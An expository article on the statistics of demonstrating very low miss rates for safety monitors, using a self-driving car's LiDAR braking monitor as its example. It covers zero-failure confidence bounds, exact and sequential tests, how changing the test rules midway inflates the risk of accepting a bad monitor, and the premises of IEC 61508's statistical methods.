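# Statistical Confidence in Very Low Miss Rates of Safety Monitors

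## What a monitor's miss rate is and how low it must be

A safety monitor is a component that watches an automated system and raises an alarm or intervenes when it detects a hazard. Self-driving cars, aircraft and nuclear power stations all have monitors. Engineers add them when they cannot show that the main system is safe enough on its own. A monitor can be much simpler than the system it watches, which makes it easier to check. It only helps if it seldom fails to respond to a hazard, and someone has to show this before the system goes into service. This is difficult when the permitted failure rate is very low, because an inadequate monitor can complete a test programme without failing once.

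Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, built a small version of the arrangement in a driving simulator. The controller, the part of the system that drives or acts and that the monitor watches, is a neural network that does all the driving, from perception to motion control. The monitor has a separate LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser light. Conventional software compares two consecutive scans, tracks the objects ahead and estimates how fast the car is approaching them. If the car gets too close to an obstacle to stop safely and the controller does not brake, the monitor triggers emergency braking.

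Here, a hazard is a situation that would end in an accident unless the monitor acted. A miss is a hazard to which the monitor does not respond in time. This includes cases where the monitor fails to detect an obstacle and cases where it detects the obstacle and brakes but the car still crashes.

To find out how often this happened, Terrosi and colleagues first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recorded trip, so that every crash from the first run was a known hazard, and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. They chose two seconds based on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the reaction time and the braking distance.

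### The miss rate and its neighbours

The miss rate is the probability that the monitor misses a hazard when one arises. Coverage is one minus the miss rate. Terrosi and colleagues calculated coverage as the number of crashes the monitor prevented divided by the number the controller would have caused without it. Across five stages of the controller's training and four levels of traffic, coverage ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, so the miss rate ranged from 0.24 to 0.46. They deliberately used an immature car to have plenty of crashes to count, and they do not present the figures as typical of real vehicles.

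The false-alarm rate has a different denominator, because it is the share of safe moments at which the monitor raises an alert. In the same simulations it lay between 0.004 and 0.01. The simulator ran at ten steps a second, so a rate of 0.005 means about one false alert for every 20 seconds of safe driving. The two rates need to be read together, since a monitor that braked all the time would have a miss rate of zero but make the car unusable. False alarms can also cause accidents, for example when a car brakes hard for no reason and is hit from behind. The replay method left such accidents out.

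Misses per mile differs from the miss rate because it also depends on how often hazards arise. A poor monitor may miss fewer hazards per mile than a good one if its controller creates fewer hazards. The accident rate covers the whole vehicle and includes accidents in which the monitor played no part, such as a collision that no braking could have prevented.

A miss rate should count missed hazards rather than camera frames, because one overlooked obstacle can cause one accident however many frames it stays overlooked. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) point out in *MTBF Model for AVs* that, over 1,000 frames, one 500-frame miss and 100 five-frame misses give the same error rate of 0.5 per frame, although the danger is quite different.

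### From a limit on accidents to a limit on misses

The hazard rate is how often hazards arise per mile or per hour of operation. If every missed hazard ends in an accident, and there are no accidents from other causes, then

accident rate = hazard rate × miss rate.

The simulated car gives an easy check. In the lightest traffic, the earliest version of the controller would have crashed 0.95 times per kilometre on its own. The monitor missed 24% of those hazards, and 0.95 × 0.24 is 0.228 crashes per kilometre. For the last version the figures were 0.29 and 43%, or about 0.125 crashes per kilometre. (The miss rate changed along with the controller, so a figure measured with one version does not simply carry over to the next.)

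This product does not assume that misses and hazards are independent, because the miss rate is already a probability *given* a hazard. Other versions of the calculation do need an assumption of independence. For example, Oboril and colleagues multiply the rate of perception errors in all driving by the share of time a car spends in situations where such an error would cause a collision. They put that share at 19.9% on German motorways, so a car that should run for a million hours between severe collisions may have one severe perception error per 200,000 hours. This is only right if errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) note in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* that hazardous surroundings may be especially hard for a perception system. In that case, the calculated collision rate is too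 low.

Dividing the permitted accident rate by the hazard rate turns a target for the vehicle into a target for the monitor. Take an illustrative car, with round numbers that describe no real vehicle:

- Hazards arise once per 10,000 miles.
- The limit is one missed hazard per 100 million miles.

In 100 million miles this car meets 10,000 hazards, and the monitor can miss at most one of them. Its miss rate must therefore be at most 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and its coverage at least 99.99%. The same limit would require a miss rate of at most 1 in 100,000 if a worse controller produced a hazard every 1,000 miles, but 1 in 1,000 would be enough if a better one produced a hazard every 100,000 miles.

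The example assigns the whole allowance to the monitor. In practice, some of it has to cover other causes of accidents. If half did, the monitor's maximum miss rate would fall to 1 in 20,000. Aviation has long divided its targets in this way. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes a general objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each is a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

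This all depends on what counts as a hazard. Popov and colleagues use a much broader definition than the one above. In drone recordings of German motorway traffic, they counted a hazard whenever a car came within five seconds of a possible collision, allowing for the car in front to brake and the car behind to accelerate. Such hazards arose about once every 18 seconds, or roughly once every third of a mile at those speeds, and lasted about four seconds on average. Nearly all of them pass harmlessly even if nobody reacts.

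With this definition, the product must also include the probability that an overlooked hazard ends in an accident, which Popov and colleagues assumed to be on the order of 1 in 10,000. In their model, a car that overlooked 1 hazard in 10,000 had an almost 2% probability of a severe accident in 9,100 hours of driving. If hazards are defined more narrowly, as situations that would end in an accident without the monitor, the extra factor is one. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 can therefore describe very different levels of safety, depending on which hazards it refers to.

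### Where numerical targets come from

How safe a system must be depends on how much risk is acceptable, which society usually leaves regulators to decide, as Littlewood observes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000). For road vehicles, the usual reference point is the human driver. The table compares the example's limit with US crash counts from *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Americans drove 3,294 billion miles in 2024.

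| Event | Number in 2024 | Vehicle miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 6,180,241 | 533,000 |
| Crash with injuries but no deaths | 1,676,700 | 1.96 million |
| Fatal crash | 36,297 | 91 million |
| Missed hazard in the example (limit) | – | 100 million |

The limit in the example is thus close to the human rate of fatal crashes. But it is stricter than that comparison suggests, because it covers missed hazards of every severity, and most crashes are not fatal. It is almost 190 times lower than the rate of all police-reported crashes.

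The human reference point also changes. There were 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, and NHTSA estimated 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in its November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

Some road safety targets are set per hour of driving. Oboril and colleagues calculate from German statistics for 2019 that motorway drivers have one accident with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours, assuming an average speed of 100 km/h. They consider it a good target for an automated car to be 10 to 100 times better than a human, which they round to one such accident per million or ten million hours.

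Aviation is stricter. Littlewood cites a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for flight control. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), current guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, bases the permitted probability of a failure on how severe its effects are. At an average of 50 miles per hour, the example's limit is one missed hazard per 2 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is five times the aviation objective for all systems together and 500 times the figure for flight control.

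Nuclear protection systems come closest to the safety monitor in the example. Such a system does nothing most of the time but must shut the reactor down when conditions become dangerous. Engineers therefore specify its probability of failure on demand, which is equivalent to a miss rate if each demand is treated as a hazard. For the software-based protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the original requirement was 10⁻⁴, the same as in the example. Littlewood reports that the experts agreed the evidence supported 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. A review of the safety case for the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ was sufficient. The shortfall in evidence would have been a serious problem if the plant had not had some slack elsewhere.

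### Probability, independence and confidence

Littlewood argues that probability applies to a software monitor because its surroundings are uncertain, and nobody knows when the next input that triggers a fault will turn up. This holds even though a program that fails on a particular input will normally fail on it every time until someone repairs it. A miss rate therefore belongs to a monitor in particular operating conditions, meaning the mix of situations the system meets in real use and how often each occurs. The same monitor may have one miss rate on dry motorways and another in city traffic at night.

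Engineers cannot measure this probability directly. A test gives only an observed frequency, the number of misses divided by the number of hazards tested, which can differ greatly from the true miss rate. Suppose that a monitor's true miss rate is 1 in 10,000 and that engineers test it on 1,000 hazards. About nine times in ten, they will see no misses, and the observed frequency will be zero. Otherwise, they will see at least one miss, and the observed frequency will be at least ten times the true rate.

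The amount of information a set of tests provides also depends on whether the tests are independent, meaning that once the miss rate is known, the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of another. A thousand hazards on different roads, with different obstacles and in different weather, may be nearly independent. But if all thousand tests replay the same pedestrian stepping out from behind the same parked van, a monitor that detects the hazard in the first replay will probably detect it in the rest, so the thousand results provide little more information than one.

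Statisticians deal with the gap between frequency and probability by calculating an upper confidence bound from the test results. If the tests were repeated many times, a 95% bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of them, so the percentage describes how reliable the method is. Littlewood, for instance, states that 99% confidence in a failure probability no worse than 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. A system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through that many demands by luck about one time in a hundred.

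A protection system slightly worse than 1 in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of passing the test. If a thousand suppliers each submitted such a system, about ten would pass, and all ten would fall short of the requirement. A pass therefore doesn't mean there is a 99% probability that the system is good enough. To get a probability about one particular system from the test result, an assessor also needs a prior confidence, which is the probability they gave the claim before seeing the result.

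A confidence level accounts only for chance in the sample. If the test hazards were easier than those on the road, or if some misses went unnoticed, the calculated bound may be too low, and raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% does not correct this error. Even an excellent monitor will have a high bound if it has faced only a few dozen hazards, so a high bound is not evidence that a monitor is bad.

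## What a test with no misses shows

The monitor in the example must miss no more than 1 hazard in 10,000. Suppose that engineers test it on 10,000 hazards and it misses none. This is weak evidence that the monitor meets the limit, because a monitor with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have a 37% chance of missing none in the same test. The test needs to include enough hazards that a monitor at the limit would rarely catch them all.

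### The zero-miss bound

Let p be the monitor's miss rate. The monitor responds in time to any one hazard with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the probability that it misses none of n hazards is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

This falls as p rises, so a monitor worse than the limit is less likely to pass than one exactly at the limit. It is therefore enough to choose n for the limit itself. For 95% confidence, a monitor at the limit should pass only 5% of the time:

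(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. The test therefore needs about 3.0/p hazards for 95% confidence. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives about 4.6/p hazards for 99% confidence.

| Limit on the miss rate | Hazards without a miss, 95% confidence | Hazards without a miss, 99% confidence |
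|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ (the example) | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

The example monitor therefore needs about 30,000 hazards without a miss. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more hazards, but a limit on the miss rate that is ten times lower takes ten times as many. For a program that may fail once in a billion runs, the same calculation gives three billion runs without a failure, which is also the figure that *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives.

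After n hazards without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. In medicine this is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, but restricted it to more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%.

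Analyzing the same results differently cannot reduce the number of tests required below about 3.0/p. If a rule accepts any monitor that catches all m hazards, it will accept a monitor whose miss rate is exactly p with probability at least (1 − p)ᵐ. This probability is above 5% whenever m is smaller than about 3.0/p. A method that needs fewer tests must therefore use other information, choose its tests differently or offer a weaker guarantee.

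It is easy to read too much into a pass. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, but a test result cannot give such a probability without a prior confidence. (An assessor who at first considers all miss rates equally likely happens to get almost the same number.)

*Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2013) illustrates another misreading with a simulated device. The device had 2,500 possible states, of which 25, or 1%, violated a safety limit. Each test drew 59 states at random, enough for 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of states are unsafe if none of those drawn violates the limit. Of 100 tests, 55 found no violation.

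A pass in a 59-draw test supports the claim that fewer than 5% of states are unsafe, which was true of this device. Pál and Makai count those 55 runs as false conclusions that the device is safe, but they are false only if "safe" means that no states are unsafe. When Pál and Makai drew 458 states per test, enough for 99% confidence in a limit of 1%, only one run in 100 found no violation. The formula predicts this rate for a device exactly at the limit.

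Splitting the data makes the bound worse. Suppose a monitor faces ten kinds of hazard, all equally common, and engineers test it on 3,000 of each kind without a miss. The bound for each kind is 1 in 1,000, and averaging the ten bounds gives 1 in 1,000 for the monitor as a whole. Pooling all 30,000 hazards gives 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the caution built into each separate bound accumulates when an assessor combines them.

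### Miles and hours

Engineers who test on the road often count miles or hours instead of hazards, because nobody can be sure how many hazards the car has met. In this case the quantity to bound is the rate of missed hazards per mile, usually written λ. Imagine dividing T miles of driving into N very short stretches, each with a probability λT/N of containing a missed hazard. The probability that none of them does is (1 − λT/N)ᴺ, which approaches e^(−λT) as the stretches get shorter. Setting this to 5% gives

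λ = 3.0/T.

Showing that the monitor meets the example's limit of one missed hazard per 100 million miles therefore takes 300 million miles without a miss. This agrees with the earlier result, since encountering 30,000 hazards at a rate of one per 10,000 miles also takes 300 million miles.

This calculation treats missed hazards as a Poisson process. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists what that implies: two events practically never coincide, the expected number of events is proportional to the amount of driving, and the events are independent. The paper takes the model from an example of unintended emergency braking in ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard. Unintended braking is a false alarm rather than a miss, but the mathematics is the same. The rate can differ between motorways and cities, as long as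 the test includes them in the same proportions as real driving.

### When the monitor misses something

If the monitor misses one or two hazards, engineers can still calculate a bound. The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, looks for the miss rate at which the observed number of misses or fewer would have a probability of only 5%. For one miss, this means solving

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

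The two terms are the probabilities of no misses and of exactly one miss. For small p, the solution is about p = 4.7/n, so a test that allows one miss needs about 4.7/p hazards. A test that allows two needs about 6.3/p. For 100 trials, Pál and Makai give exact limits on the failure rate of 2.95%, 4.66% and 6.16% after zero, one and two failures. These are close to the approximate values of 3.0%, 4.7% and 6.3%.

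The next table applies this to the example's limit of 1 in 10,000. The last column uses the normal approximation, a common shortcut that adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed frequency.

| Misses observed | Hazards needed, exact bound | Hazards needed, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 26,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 43,300 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 86,800 |
| 10 | 170,000 | 152,000 |
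| 100 | 1,181,000 | 1,164,000 |

The normal approximation is useless when a test has no misses. The observed miss rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the upper bound is also zero, even if the monitor was tested on only one hazard. With one miss, the bound is still far too low. If a test is long enough for a monitor to miss three hazards on average, the nominal 95% bound falls below the true rate whenever the monitor misses none or only one. This happens in about 20% of tests instead of the intended 5%.

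A larger sample doesn't by itself make the normal approximation accurate. Pál and Makai use a better version of it for samples of more than 50, but after a test with no misses it still gives an upper limit of 2.7/n instead of 3.0/n. The approximation's accuracy depends on the expected number of misses, which is only about five for 50,000 hazards at a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, notes that published models for self-driving cars from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all used the shortcut of a normal distribution, although it is inaccurate for low crash counts. Young replaces it with the "mid-P" method, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For a single count of zero, mid-P would give a bound of 2.3/n. This is lower than the exact bound and does not guarantee 95% confidence, because a monitor with a true miss rate of 2.5/n has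 an 8% chance of missing nothing in the test, which would make its bound too low.

The exact bound errs in the other direction. Pál and Makai call it very conservative because it can hold in well over 95% of tests. They advise against using it unless the stated confidence must be a strict minimum. Safety claims usually require that, so the extra caution is reasonable.

### Whether a good monitor passes

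The 5% in these calculations limits the risk of accepting an inadequate monitor. A manufacturer also needs to know how likely an adequate one is to pass. If the true miss rate is a fraction f of the limit, the expected number of misses in a 95% zero-miss test is 3.0f, and the monitor passes with probability e^(−3.0f). The table compares this test with longer ones that allow one or two misses at the same confidence.

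| True miss rate | No misses allowed (30,000 hazards) | One allowed (47,400) | Two allowed (63,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the limit | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1/10 of the limit | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 1/2 of the limit | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| At the limit | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A monitor with a miss rate one-tenth of the limit still fails the zero-miss test about one time in four, and a monitor with a miss rate half the limit usually fails. To have a 95% chance of passing, the example monitor would need a miss rate of about 1 in 584,000, which is about 58 times lower than the limit. The same formula gives Pál and Makai's simulated device, which had 1% unsafe states against a limit of 5%, a 55% chance of passing.

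The zero-miss test needs the fewest hazards, so it makes sense when engineers expect the monitor to be far better than the limit. If they expect it to be only a few times better, they should plan a longer test that allows some misses. They have to choose before seeing any results.

### Changing the rules midway

Suppose that engineers plan a zero-miss test with 30,000 hazards, and the monitor misses one. They might extend the test to 47,400 hazards, the number that a one-miss test requires, and accept the monitor if it misses nothing more. Each test has a 5% chance of accepting a monitor exactly at the limit, but the combination has a higher one:

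- The monitor passes the original test with probability 5%.
- It misses exactly one of the first 30,000 hazards with probability 15%. It then gets through the other 17,400 without a miss with probability 17%. Multiplying the two gives 2.6%.

The total chance of accepting a monitor at the limit is 7.6%. It rises to 9.4% if the engineers are also willing to extend the test to 63,000 hazards and accept two misses. If they keep extending the test in this way without end, they are certain to accept such a monitor eventually.

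The engineers can plan for an extension. For example, they could test 34,000 hazards and accept the monitor if it misses none. If it misses exactly one, they extend the test to a total of 53,300 hazards and accept the monitor if it misses no more. A monitor at the limit then has a 5% chance of passing. A monitor ten times better than the limit has a 91% chance, including about a 71% chance of passing at the first stage. The calculation is valid because the engineers fixed both stages in advance.

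A more common practice is to repair the monitor after a miss and start the test again, discarding the old results. If the repairs make no real difference, each round gives a monitor whose miss rate is at the limit another 5% chance of passing, even though every version has to pass a complete test. After ten rounds, the chance that it has passed at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and after 14 it is more than half.

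A repair can lower the miss rate, but passing the final test does not show whether it did. One remedy is to split the 5% risk across the rounds. If the engineers allow ten attempts and limit the risk in each to 0.5%, every round needs about 5.3/p hazards, or 53,000 in the example. At the least, they should report how many versions failed before one passed.

### Bounds that stay valid whenever testing stops

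Engineers seldom know in advance when they will want to stop a test, because they may run out of money or the results may look good enough early. An ordinary confidence bound holds only if they fixed the sample size before seeing any data. A confidence sequence lets them stop at any time. It gives a new upper bound after every trial, and with 95% probability all of these bounds are at or above the true miss rate, however long testing goes on.

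*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a short proof that a guarantee covering the whole sequence of bounds is equivalent to one that holds under every stopping rule. If all the bounds in the sequence are correct, the one at the moment of stopping is correct too. Conversely, one possible rule is to stop at the first wrong bound, so a guarantee that holds under every rule must cover the whole sequence. Engineers can therefore check the bound as often as they like and accept the monitor as soon as the bound falls below the limit.

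The simplest way to build such a sequence is to spread the permitted 5% over all sample sizes. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives the nth sample size a share proportional to 1/n², so that the shares add up to 5%. This is inefficient for rare misses, since applying it to the zero-miss bound raises the requirement in the example from 30,000 hazards to about 286,000. The paper combines the shares with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the average of any quantity with a limited range. Even at one fixed sample size, that inequality would require 150 million hazards to establish a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

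Betting gives a much more efficient construction, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) sets out in general form. For example, a gambler could start with a capital of 1 and bet against the claim that the monitor's miss rate is 1 in 10,000 or worse. The capital grows by 0.009% each time the monitor responds to a hazard and falls by almost exactly 90% with each miss. At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, gains and losses balance on average, and at a higher miss rate the gambler loses on average.

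A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville states that capital in such a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 times its starting value. If it does get there, the engineers can accept the monitor with 95% confidence, whatever made them stop at that point. The requirements are only moderately higher than those of tests with a fixed size:

| Misses so far | Fixed test for that number of misses | Betting test |
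|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 33,300 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 58,900 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,500 |

The betting test needs 11% more hazards in the best case, but the engineers no longer have to decide beforehand how many misses to allow. With bets of this size, if a monitor's miss rate is below the limit but more than about 40% of it, the capital tends to shrink and may never reach 20, even though the monitor is good enough. Smaller bets would give such a monitor a better chance of passing but would make the test longer for a very good one.

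Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, average over the whole range of bet sizes instead of choosing one. They study when a developer can stop testing an AI system such as a coding agent. They assume that developers can repair or prepare for the kinds of failure they already know, so they bound the probability that the next task will produce a kind that has not come up before. On a dataset of real coding sessions, their bound was tighter than a standard estimate, even one valid only for a fixed sample size.

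This bound doesn't solve the problem of repairing and restarting, even though the count continues after each new kind of failure. It limits the probability of a new kind of failure, which is different from a miss rate. A monitor could keep missing pedestrians in the dark without adding to that probability. The bound also leaves out failures that a repair introduces, because it describes the system that the developers tested.

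The number of samples that other general methods need depends on the problem. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) describes bounds for averages that are less than twice as wide as ordinary bounds over a very large range of sample sizes. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) convert any fixed-size test into one that can stop early. At each step, they calculate the probability that the original test would reject the claim being tested if that claim were true from then on, and they stop when this probability is high enough. They report that this substantially reduces the number of samples needed. No such reduction is possible for a zero-miss test that already uses the minimum of 3.0/p hazards.

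### The four premises

All these bounds, fixed or sequential, depend on the same four premises:

- The tests are independent.
- They match the operating conditions.
- Someone notices every miss.
- The system does not change.

Safety standards list similar conditions. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 (IEC, 2000), part of the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives the zero-miss bound for existing software with a record of use, such as operating systems and compilers. The annex requires test inputs with the same distribution as in operation, statistically independent runs, an adequate way of detecting failures, and more than 100 tests with no failures. Anyone who combines experience from several sites must also make sure that they all used the same software version.

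The annex lists the number of failure-free demands or hours needed for each safety integrity level (SIL), the standard's grade of reliability. For SIL 3 in continuous operation, IEC gives 300 million hours at 95% confidence, while Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives 30 million. Both figures come from 3/p. They differ because SIL 3 covers failure rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, and IEC uses the lower rate while Ladkin uses the higher.

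Ladkin and Littlewood think the annex says too little about the conditions it depends on. Assessors told them that some developers simply "put in the numbers" from their operating records and claim the corresponding level. In one typical case, a client has logs showing about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use the system for a SIL 3 function. That figure is large enough by Ladkin's table, but is of no use unless the client can also show that the premises hold.

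Tests of software may not be independent, because a program can carry state over from one test to the next. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) gives the example of a program with a counter that overflows after 255. If the counter keeps its value between runs, whether the program fails depends on how often it has already run. A device that shuts down a nuclear reactor avoids this by resetting all its memory after every shutdown command, so that each demand starts from the same state.

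A monitor with some memory can still respond to each demand independently of earlier ones. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a temperature monitor that stores recent readings to detect a rapid rise. The stored readings cover only a short period, so the previous demand doesn't affect the response to the next. The same could be true of a car's monitor that compares consecutive LiDAR scans, provided that nothing else accumulates between hazards.

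Requiring independent runs can greatly reduce the amount of usable data. In one worked example, IEC starts with 7.5 million runs of a program and assumes that only one in a hundred meets the prerequisites, which leaves 75,000. With no failures, the 95% bound rises from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. IEC describes the one-in-a-hundred estimate as conservative but doesn't explain how to arrive at it.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in the test and in later use must have identical distributions, not just similar ones. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode. A certain combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then stops performing its safety function. The combination never appears in the operating records but occurs now and then in the new application, so the software fails regularly there even though the two sets of inputs are otherwise the same.

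The difference may also be in something nobody regards as an input. The developers of another program assured its assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Ladkin and Littlewood go too far, however, when they conclude that the operating system's recorded input sequences would have to recur exactly. A random sample can represent future inputs without containing them, just as an opinion poll can represent voters it didn't interview. The new inputs need to come from the same distribution, which is already difficult to show for an operating system in a new application.

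Critics of these methods cite a program that always fails on 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail the next day. From those hours, the formula gives a reassuring bound of about 9 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. Ladkin replies that the date is an input to this program, and that no such calculation can give confidence about an input that the test left out. He is right, but engineers still have to know which inputs matter.

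IEC asks for an "adequate" mechanism to detect failures, but Ladkin and Littlewood require one that detects every failure. The calculation concerns all the failures that happen, including those nobody notices, and one failure can hide another. For example, a monitor may miss a pedestrian who then jumps back, and the log will show an uneventful trip.

The formula multiplies by the same 1 − p for every test, so the miss rate p has to stay the same during the test and afterwards. An update can change it. In the mailing-list discussion *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, one contributor wants the annex to state in "big red letters" that the method does not work for software that has been through many versions.

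The betting test does not remove this problem. If engineers kept the accumulated capital after updating the monitor, reaching 20 would show only that some version had a miss rate below the limit, not necessarily the current one. An update to the controller can also invalidate the monitor's test results, even if the monitor stays the same, because the monitor's miss rate can change with the controller, as it did in the driving simulations of Terrosi and colleagues.

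## How much driving the bound requires, and whether testing the monitor alone reduces it

The bound for the example monitor requires 300 million miles of driving without a missed hazard, and neither the car nor its software may change during that time. At an average of 50 miles per hour, this would take one car almost 700 years. Aviation faced the same difficulty long before self-driving cars, because its permitted failure rates are even lower.

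### Life testing of flight software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to show by testing that flight software has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. The two NASA researchers started from five premises:

- Testers treat the software as a black box. They supply inputs and check outputs, but do not look at how the program works.
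- Failures are random because the inputs are. The program itself does not wear out.
- Every input has the same probability p of causing a failure. If p changed during a flight, testers would have to measure it separately for each stage, which would take even longer.
- Inputs arrive at a constant rate of K per hour. The probability of a failure within t hours is then 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt).
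- The tests run in real operating conditions and at normal speed, on a limited number of copies. Fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that Butler and Finelli thought more than ten copies would rarely be affordable.

A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in 10 hours corresponds to an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. The table shows how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure.

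| Copies under test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even then, a single failure would not be enough to judge the system. Butler and Finelli also designed a test that stops at the third failure. It has a 5% chance of rejecting a system that meets the requirement and about a 1% chance of accepting one that is ten times worse. With 10,000 copies, the test would take 342 years on average.

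These plans all require observing failures. A zero-miss test does not, but it would take just as long. It requires 3.0/10⁻¹⁰ hours, or 30 billion hours, which 10,000 copies would again need 342 years to accumulate.

Repairing the software during the test does not shorten the test enough either. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers had removed one bug after another from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure probabilities and extended it to the required level of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Reaching that level would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates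 assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, which nobody can check.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem by asking how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to keep going. Suppose that an assessor at first considers all failure rates λ equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is Te^(−λT). The chance of surviving another S hours is e^(−λS) for a given λ, and averaging it over this density gives

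T/(T + S).

For S = T this is one half, so a period without failures gives only an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. Likewise, after 300 million miles without a missed hazard, the example car would have an even chance of driving the next 300 million without one. It would have a 95% chance of doing so for the next 16 million, one-nineteenth of the distance already driven. An assessor who wants to claim more needs a reason from outside the test to have favoured low failure rates from the start.

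### Systems that seldom have to act

Butler and Finelli allowed for one exception. If testing one input takes R hours, and P is the permitted probability of failure in a mission of t hours, the average test time until the first failure is about

RKt/P.

A system that receives few inputs therefore needs less testing, if each test is quick. The next table again uses a limit of 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission and assumes that every test takes a tenth of a second.

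| Inputs in operation | Average test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help with the systems they had in mind. A flight controller needs ten or more inputs per second, and testers cannot slow it down. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, so R tends to rise as K falls. Someone or something must also check whether each output is right, which can take longer than producing it.

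A safety monitor is a better candidate for testing in simulation. In the example, a hazard arises about once every 200 hours. If engineers could simulate each hazard in one minute, 30,000 hazards would take 500 hours on a single computer, compared with 6 million hours of driving.

The "input" in this calculation is a whole hazard, from the moment an obstacle comes into view until the car has stopped or hit it. The monitor built by Terrosi and colleagues also processes ten LiDAR scans a second during safe driving, when it must not brake. A quick test that includes only hazards therefore can't measure false alarms.

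Engineers might not need statistics for very simple monitors. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, suggests testing every input that requires the monitor to act, which is feasible if there are only a few million. His test environment ran 320 cases per second on each processor core, and most of that time was spent working out the correct answer. He estimated that a 32-core computer could, within a day, test every input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on/off switches, about 134 million combinations.

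A car's monitor has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Two 16-bit distance readings alone have 4.3 billion combinations, and a LiDAR scan contains many thousands of readings.

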